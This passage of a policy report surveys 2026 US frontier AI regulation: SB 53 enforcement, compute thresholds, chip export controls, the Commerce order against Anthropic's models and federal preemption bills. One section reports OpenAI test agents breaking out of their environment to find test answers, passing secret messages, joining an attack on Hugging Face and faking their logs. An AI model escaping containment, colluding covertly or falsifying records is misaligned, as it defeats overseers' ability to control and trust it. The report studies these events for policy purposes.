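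The Midas Project's later allegations are easier to check. In May OpenAI published the framework that SB 53 requires, in which it promised to rate each new model from tier one to tier three in four risk categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. These match the four risks in the EU's Code of Practice. But according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026), OpenAI gave no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

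OpenAI again said it had complied, citing assessments under its older Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project replied that that framework does not assess loss of control. On these facts The Midas Project has a strong case, because SB 53 lets a company choose its own rules but requires it to follow them. Still, if each release counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

SB 53 also failed to make OpenAI report its models' attack on Hugging Face in July. The company had switched off the models' safety filters to test how well they could hack, and the models broke out of the test environment to look for the test's answers. About 1,200 agents found a message board where they could leave one another secret messages, and 700 joined the attack. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for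 a report.

KQED explains this partly by saying that SB 53 excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. But the law excludes only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing hacking. Mission Local describes an investigation by the research nonprofit METR, which found that the agents also faked parts of their own activity logs. That could reasonably count as reportable deception, though the state would also have had to find that it showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

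SB 53 also gave the state no right to an independent audit. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate, but it limited them to an 18-day period, and they agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

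Later that month, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had previously opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Arnold and Llerena, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, argue that the incident shows the need for better information-sharing rules.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The suit he filed in November cites unfair competition and public nuisance law on its first page, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of every incident. If that is true, the reporting duty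 has missed nearly all the evidence it was meant to collect.

Private groups cannot seek penalties under SB 53, so when four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November, they also relied on unfair competition law (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

### The dispute over compute thresholds

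Two 2024 papers set out the main positions on compute thresholds. *Training Compute Thresholds*, by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, defends them as a first filter because training compute tends to rise with capability, developers can estimate it before training a model, and outsiders can check it roughly from the number of chips. But Heim and Koessler consider compute too crude a measure to decide which safeguards a model needs. Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* counters that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold is likely to miss dangerous models.

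A high threshold spares small companies. Performing 10^26 operations takes about 56 million chip-hours, on the European Commission's assumptions about Nvidia's H100 chip. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost about $112 million, excluding staff and data.

In October 2025, shortly after Newsom signed SB 53, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) cited outside estimates that only a few models had crossed California's threshold of 10^26 operations, including some from OpenAI and xAI. It expected other major developers to follow soon. The research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025. Both numbers are estimates, because many developers do not publish their training compute, and both are probably much higher now. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by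 the end of 2028. A fixed threshold therefore covers more models every year, including some no longer near the frontier.

Better algorithms cause the opposite problem. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, though the true figure could be anywhere from five to 14. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations two years later with an eighth as many:

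10^26 ÷ 2^3 = 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, is a real example of a capable model far below the threshold. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a thirtieth of California's threshold. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on math and coding tests. The Carnegie Endowment points out that SB 53 would not cover DeepSeek's latest models as of October 2025, although US government tests suggested that attackers could hijack them far more easily than they could hijack comparable American models.

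Distillation makes capable small models even cheaper to produce. DeepSeek trained several on the outputs of its larger model, R1, and reported that one with 32 billion parameters beat OpenAI's o1-mini on various tests. SB 53 counts the operations used to train and modify the small model but has no provision for counting those used to train the larger one. New York's original bill would have covered some distilled models, but the amendments removed that coverage.

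Developers can also improve results by using more compute when people run the model, and this compute does not count towards the threshold. OpenAI's o1 did better on hard problems when it had longer to work on them, and a company can run hundreds of copies of a model together, as happened by accident in July.

Evidence since 2024 mostly supports Hooker's view of what a threshold misses. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. But in July, OpenAI avoided a duty to report the attack because SB 53 defines an incident narrowly, not because of the threshold. OpenAI accepts that the law applies to it. A lower threshold would have covered more companies without making that attack reportable.

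### Capability tests and company size

Lawmakers could instead base legal duties on tests of what a model can do. Companies already run such tests. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, which means the model can carry out advanced cyberattacks on its own. A law could require stricter safeguards for any model that reached that level, even if its developer used little compute.

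But nobody can test a model before it exists, so this trigger would come too late for risks that arise during training. Someone must also decide which new models to test and who should test them. Developers have a reason to choose easy tests if a high score would bring heavier duties. Much as Heim and Koessler proposed, regulators could first use compute to identify large models that need scrutiny, then use capability tests to decide which safeguards those models need. They would still need another way to find dangerous small models, such as requiring developers to test any model distilled from one already known to be dangerous.

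Another option is to regulate companies by size. SB 53's revenue test does this in part, but a startup with billions of dollars from investors and few customers could train a frontier model without having to publish a safety framework. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan's proposed trigger, spending on AI research, would cover that startup. The original RAISE Act's test for a large developer, more than $100 million in total spending on compute to train frontier models, would also cover it. Neither test would cover a small group that fine-tuned a powerful open-weight model for hacking.

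A third possibility is to keep the compute threshold but raise it as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would capture 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. Regulators could then concentrate on the frontier, but a model that was dangerous enough to regulate in 2026 might no longer be covered in 2028 just because other models had grown larger.

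By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change SB 53's definitions. It must consider how simple the test for coverage is, whether companies can tell before training that they will be covered, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A test based on training compute meets these criteria better than one based on capabilities.

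## US export controls on chips and models

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish information, but neither lets an official stop a release. The federal government used export control law to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Congress wrote that law mainly for weapons technology and civilian goods with military uses. The Commerce Department had used it to restrict AI chips since 2022, but had never applied it to models that customers were already using.

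### How the chip controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology. A company that wants to send a listed item to a restricted country must apply for a licence, naming the buyer and the intended use. BIS can approve the application, approve it with conditions or refuse it. It has generally presumed that it will refuse applications to send the most advanced chips to China. The rules also apply to resale, so a Malaysian company that buys Nvidia servers legally may need an American licence to resell them to a buyer in Shenzhen.

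BIS decides which chips to control mainly by a score called total processing performance. This is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is:

989 × 16 = 15,824

The main limit is 4,800, with lower limits for some chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area. Applying the same formula to other Nvidia chips shows how the rules on sales to China have changed:

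| Nvidia chip | Score | Rule on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | Licence required since 2022 |
| H800 | 15,824 | Made for China; licence required since October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | Made for China; licence required since April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,824 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| B200 | 36,000 | Presumption of refusal under the January 2026 rule |

The first rules, in October 2022, covered only chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia therefore made the H800, which matched the H100 in speed but had slower connections. BIS closed this loophole a year later by dropping the connection speed test. Nvidia then made the H20, which scored just under 2,400, one of the lower limits.

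BIS can also require a single company to get a licence for a particular product, without changing the published rules, by sending it an "is-informed letter". Nvidia received such letters about the A100 and H100 in August 2022 and about the H20 in April 2025. The Commerce Department also used an is-informed letter against Anthropic.

### From the diffusion rule to the Nvidia hearing

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the Framework for AI Diffusion. It would have required licences to export advanced chips almost everywhere, with generous exceptions for 18 close allies, and capped the computing power most other countries could buy. It also covered the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but not those of open-weight models. Reason's *Trump Is Repeating Biden's AI Mistakes*, an opinion article, attacked the framework as a global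 licensing regime that would hold back innovation and hurt American businesses.

In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply with the framework, the Trump administration said it would not enforce it. The older controls on China remained, but the administration began to treat them as negotiable. It stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, allowed them again in July and agreed in August that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of the revenue. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

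In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the US government. The Senate's version of that year's defence bill contained the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China, but the final bill left it out. In January 2026 BIS adopted its rule on case-by-case review, which requires an independent American laboratory to test the chips and caps a company's shipments of each product to China at half the number it sells in the United States.

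A Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 examined enforcement of the export controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said in May 2025 that there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. At the hearing, he testified that he believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He also said Nvidia had complied with the controls, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company, but lawmakers signalled that they would keep investigating.

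### What the chip controls slowed and what got through

The best evidence that the controls slowed Chinese developers is what the developers themselves have said. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. China has also struggled to replace those chips. In June 2025 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Kessler had an interest in showing that the policy worked, but controls on chipmaking equipment would make such a shortage likely.

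Smuggling has also been large. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s in one place, running at 50% of peak speed, they could perform 10^26 operations in about 17 days. The smuggled chips are probably scattered among many buyers, which makes the real threat smaller. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced a case against one network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

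Chinese companies got some of their most important computing power legally. DeepSeek trained V3, the model that would have fallen far below California's threshold, on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had been free to sell in China for the first year of the controls. Chinese companies can also rent controlled chips in data centres abroad. BIS has long held that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. That view mattered again when the Commerce Department tried to control access to models.

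The total effect of the controls is uncertain because nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without them. They have probably made large training runs in China slower and more expensive, and they have given Chinese companies strong reasons to use computing power more efficiently and develop their own chips.

### Executive Order 14409

The dispute over access to models began with Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking skill. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 but withheld it from wide release. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave agencies 60 days to set up two things.

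A classified test measures how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, decides in consultation with other officials which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Coverage therefore depends on a model's capability rather than its training compute, but developers cannot read the standard.

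The other is a voluntary framework, under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before giving it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The partners can then look for flaws in their own systems before attackers have the same tool. A May draft had allowed the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

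The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary system is weak because major developers could decline to take part. Ten days later the Commerce Department showed that it could restrict them in another way.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

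Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners through Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. Anthropic let the government test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

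Researchers at Amazon then reported a way round those safeguards. On the evening of Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company would need an individual licence to give either model to any "foreign person" anywhere (quoted in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). He threatened criminal and civil penalties. He cited a risk that foreign military intelligence services would use the models, but apparently gave no facts to support this.

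Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order covered a French engineer in Boston as well as one in Paris. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Online providers seldom know their customers' citizenship. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not mention.

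The legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied on two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and the other allows BIS to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. BIS had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its parameters or source code, as controlled technology. It had also said in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export.

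A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests its supporters thought BIS lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking skill gave the government a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but says a worldwide requirement covering every foreigner had no precedent.

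The Commerce Department relaxed the order on 26 June, letting certain trusted American organisations, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026).

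### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic called the finding narrow and said it exposed none of the hacking skill that set Mythos apart. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws. In the one case where Fable 5 had shown how to exploit a flaw, every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

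Anthropic ran these tests itself and stood to gain a great deal from the result, but the company had some outside support. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

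Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. If Anthropic's account of the bypass is right, users lost the model for more than two weeks and got back a slightly less useful one, and the benefit was blocking something other models could already do. The government has published no evidence that would show whether it knew of a greater danger.

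### GPT-5.6 and the choice of customers

While the Anthropic order was still in effect, the White House's cyber policy office and its science and technology office asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

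OpenAI began the limited preview on 26 June. It said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the model did not reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own framework. The model had found bugs in Chromium and Firefox but had not independently produced a complete working attack under the test conditions. OpenAI also said that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending against attacks.

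After more tests by CAISI, OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. A source told Axios that the administration had approved the release, but a White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models (Axios, *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026).

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
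|---|---|---|
| What the government did | Imposed a licence requirement | Made a request |
| When | Three days after release | Before release |
| Who had access meanwhile | Nobody at first; some US organisations used Mythos 5 from 26 June | A small group of partners |
| How long it lasted | 12 to 30 June | 26 June to 9 July |

The White House's description is legally correct, because no statute or order made OpenAI wait. But OpenAI had just watched the government shut down a competitor's best product in one evening, so refusing would have been risky. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, calls the result a "soft compliance system" in which a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a national security risk (cited in 高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*).

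The government soon appeared to be choosing the companies' customers too. On 17 July CNBC reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Until then, Anthropic had chosen the members of Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had run a similar programme called Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the report as saying that both programmes' member lists now needed government approval. The White House said that participation was voluntary. CNBC relied on two anonymous sources familiar with the matter, but OpenAI had already confirmed that it shared its list of preview partners with the government.

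### The unpublished framework

The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August and presented it on 4 August at a closed meeting with more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. According to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), the administration said it did not plan to publish the document. Fortune (2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had seen a draft and suggested changes in July.

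The text is known only from people who attended. It covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" (Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026)). Companies the White House did not invite could not learn its contents, and it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). 高 adds that no single department or official was responsible for dealing with the companies.

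The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) listed in *The Many Open Questions* what outsiders did not know, including which models it covered and who had access to it. By then, a coalition of groups from the left and right had called for its publication. Stan (2026) complains in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that have read the rules are the big ones, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A startup cannot prepare for a review whose standard it has never seen, so secrecy favours companies that already talk to the White House.

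### The government's case for acting early and in secret

An access control can prevent harm faster than any other kind of rule. If a model could help an attacker break into hospitals or banks, a lawsuit after the attack would be too late. The letter to Anthropic took effect within hours, while SB 53 would at most have produced a report.

The government also has information that companies and courts do not. Intelligence agencies may know that a foreign service is trying to use a particular model, and could lose their source if they had to say so in public. Publishing the test of hacking skill would also show rivals which skills the NSA considers most dangerous, and developers could train their models to score just below the limit. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the capabilities of the most advanced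 models to nuclear weapons on the day the Anthropic order ended.

Even a short delay can be valuable. An electricity grid operator that gets a powerful model a month before the public can use it to find and fix flaws before attackers use the same model to find them. This argument supports the staged release of GPT-5.6 better than it supports the order against Fable 5, because Fable 5 was already public and the order also took it away from American defenders.

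These arguments support an emergency power and keeping some evidence secret, but not keeping the whole framework secret, including its definitions, deadlines and qualifications for trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the tests would remain classified, but government-funded research centres that take no money from developers would assess them independently. The federal standards agency would publish the criteria for trusted partners. At present, the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch an error.

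### Objections to unwritten rules

Several of the administration's critics, who disagree on much else, say that it has created a licensing system without admitting it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the arrangement a de facto, involuntary system of preapproval as early as 26 June. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches the same conclusion from the left. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created a mandatory licence by executive order without statutory authority. Export control law may supply that authority for foreign users, if courts accept that remote access is an export, but it was not designed to decide whether Americans may use an American product.

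Without a published standard, it is also hard to learn anything from the June order. Anthropic had taken part in voluntary testing and still lost its models three days after launch. It said that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop all new frontier releases, since nobody can make a model's safeguards perfect. Fortune reports that five Democratic senators sent the administration a letter asking it to explain its "unpredictable approach".

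The problem for Anthropic's customers was that they had no notice, whereas ByteDance gave users of its Doubao characters 12 days. Businesses had built Fable 5 into software that wrote code or dealt with their own customers, and Greenberg Traurig warned that some might be calling the model indirectly without realising it. Anthropic's older models remained available, which limited the damage, but businesses still had to check that a replacement worked. Some European lawmakers described the US government's ability to cut off access as a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to develop its own AI.

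The risk of political favour is harder to assess. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had responded by labelling the company a "supply-chain risk", so it is reasonable to suspect retaliation. But the government soon restricted OpenAI as well, and the Center for American Progress concedes that another administration might have acted similarly against Mythos. The Center worries more about secret rules. Under them, an administration could, for example, give one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse the other, and the public might never find out.

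In its statement on 12 June, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". At the end of June it asked for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. This position is partly in Anthropic's interest because the rules would also bind its competitors, but they would permanently subject Anthropic to the government's power to block releases. Congress has not passed such a law, though a Senate draft addresses blocking releases.

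### Open-weight models

All of this depends on a company that can switch a model off, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do once people have copies. Running one copy doesn't take much hardware. At one byte each, DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the parameters fit on five such chips:

671 ÷ 141 ≈ 4.8

An ordinary server holds eight chips, which is enough to run DeepSeek's model and leave room for the memory that conversations need. DeepSeek used about 2,000 chips to train the model, and a company would need many thousands to serve millions of users. Chip controls can therefore make it harder to train an open-weight model or offer it on a large scale, but they can hardly prevent a small group of hackers from renting one server.

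The August framework excludes open-weight models. TechCentral.ie suggests the aim is to help the United States compete with China, whose companies publish many of the best open-weight models. The exemption protects American open-weight developers from delay, but it also means that the government reviews only the models it could still withdraw after release. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, says that a voluntary framework for closed models alone "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies.

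Officials told the industry on 4 August that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. A review before publication would make more sense for these models than for closed ones, since it is the last chance to act. But developers would have to agree to take part, and DeepSeek or Moonshot would have little reason to send an unreleased model to the NSA.

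Restricting a closed model therefore mostly delays access to its capabilities until an open-weight model can match them, which may not take long. Hogue-Spears wrote in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built* in summer 2026 that no Chinese company had yet released a model in Mythos's class, but that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3, published in July, was already near the top in tests of coding and carrying out tasks independently.

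China may reduce that flow of models itself. According to Hogue-Spears, China's Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, another Chinese AI developer, to discuss restricting foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Hogue-Spears reports no decision. China could attach access conditions to its existing filing system for AI services, and Hogue-Spears expects it to prefer models that users reach through monitored servers over models they can download.

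That would be a difficult choice for Beijing, because open-weight models have been China's most successful way of spreading its AI abroad, especially in poorer countries. If China did restrict them, American controls on closed models would stay effective for longer, because freely available equivalents would take longer to appear. Researchers and companies elsewhere would lose an important alternative to American models, only months after Washington had shown how suddenly access to those models could end.

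## The fight over federal preemption of state AI laws

The Commerce Department used export law against Fable 5 because Congress had never passed a law on frontier models. States have been filling that gap, and since 2025 Congress has debated whether to stop them. Lawmakers have had to choose which state laws to override and which to spare, so the dispute is a useful test of whether rules on what AI products do to their users compete for political support with rules on what AI models can do.

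Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject entirely, and both are forms of preemption. A federal law can set a floor, which allows stricter state rules, or a ceiling, which prohibits them. If a federal law gave developers ten days to report a safety incident, New York could enforce its 72-hour deadline only if the federal rule were a floor. A president cannot preempt state law by executive order without authority from Congress or the Constitution.

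### From the moratorium to the December order

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years, including laws on chatbots and model developers. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a shorter moratorium with an exception for child safety, then abandoned the deal because she thought it still left children exposed. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

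*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republicans were seeking support for similar language again by November. They failed to get it into the annual defence bill. According to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, some Republicans had wanted a compromise that let states keep protecting children and preventing fraud.

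President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. In it, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and withhold some broadband funding from the states that had them. He also told his advisers to draft a federal law overriding state AI laws that conflicted with the administration's policy.

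Under the order, the advisers could not propose overriding state laws on child safety. But this exception covered only the draft legislation, so the order left the task force free to sue over a state chatbot law for children. The threat of lawsuits did not deter the states much. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that they were increasingly regulating AI.

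In a legislative framework described in Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House said states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security. States could still enforce "laws of general applicability", including laws to protect children. That wording could leave laws on companion chatbots in doubt. Unlike a ban on sexual exploitation, which applies to everyone, SB 243 applies only to chatbots, so it is arguably not a general law.

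### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would bar states for three years from having or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development means what a developer does before deployment, such as setting training objectives, training the model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still regulate the deployment and use of models and of products built on them. General laws and common-law claims such as product liability would also survive, so the families suing OpenAI could continue their lawsuits.

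The draft therefore threatened SB 53 and the RAISE Act but largely left the companion laws in place, and DLA Piper interprets it the same way in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. In *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois by turning their main requirements into national standards, which state attorneys general could help enforce. It would simply preempt a California law requiring summaries of training data and part of another on watermarks. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the bill itself does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

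SB 1119, California's newest chatbot law, is harder to classify because it requires an operator to assess risks to children before releasing a chatbot. If the chatbot is built on a model already on the market, the assessment comes after the model is deployed, so the draft would not preempt the requirement. But if OpenAI released a new model and a new version of ChatGPT on the same day, it could argue that California was regulating development. California could reply that its law regulates the offering of a product, which the draft leaves to the states. California's argument is stronger, but a court might take much of the three years to decide.

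The draft would also have imposed federal duties, some stricter than California's. Large frontier developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by the government, to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation, while SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation. The draft also counted any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report its models' attack on Hugging Face, which SB 53 did not require. The assessment requirement would expire after three years, along with the ban on state laws.

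More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a bipartisan letter against the preemption clause, according to Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, calling preemption a "non-starter". Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn a floor into a "federal ceiling". A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal attempt so far but said Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

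### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, states could not impose new duties on developers concerning transparency, outside audits and verification, or incident reports for catastrophic risk. They could still regulate how people and companies deploy and use AI, and the bill expressly preserves laws protecting minors. The summary says the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but it also says the clause prohibits "new" obligations, which leaves unclear whether those existing laws would remain in force.

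*The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and the developer would normally receive notice and a chance to fix the problem first. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and it could be renewed only on new findings. The federal government could not use any other power to restrict a frontier model because of such a risk.

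This is much closer to the statutory process Anthropic asked for in June than the letter it received was. But the secretary's letter cited foreign military intelligence, not an imminent catastrophe, so a future administration could argue that export law remained available for a similar case. Courts also could not review a provisional order until a final order was issued, except on constitutional grounds. The restrictions on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so a provisional order of the same length would have ended before an ordinary court challenge could begin.

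The changes won over some critics, including Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had objected to the June draft but endorsed the new bill, according to Capitol Releases. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. King supports the bill but criticises its strictest tier, which covers only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending. Like SB 53's revenue test, that tier would miss a company with huge investments but no revenue. King also notes that the bill would let officials raise its compute threshold but not lower it as algorithms improve.

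LegiScan lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The wording matters because small changes to the preemption clause could decide whether SB 53 survives. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

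### The Senate talks

Senate negotiators are discussing a bill that would give the federal government stronger power over AI models and might override state laws more broadly. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a September Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court.

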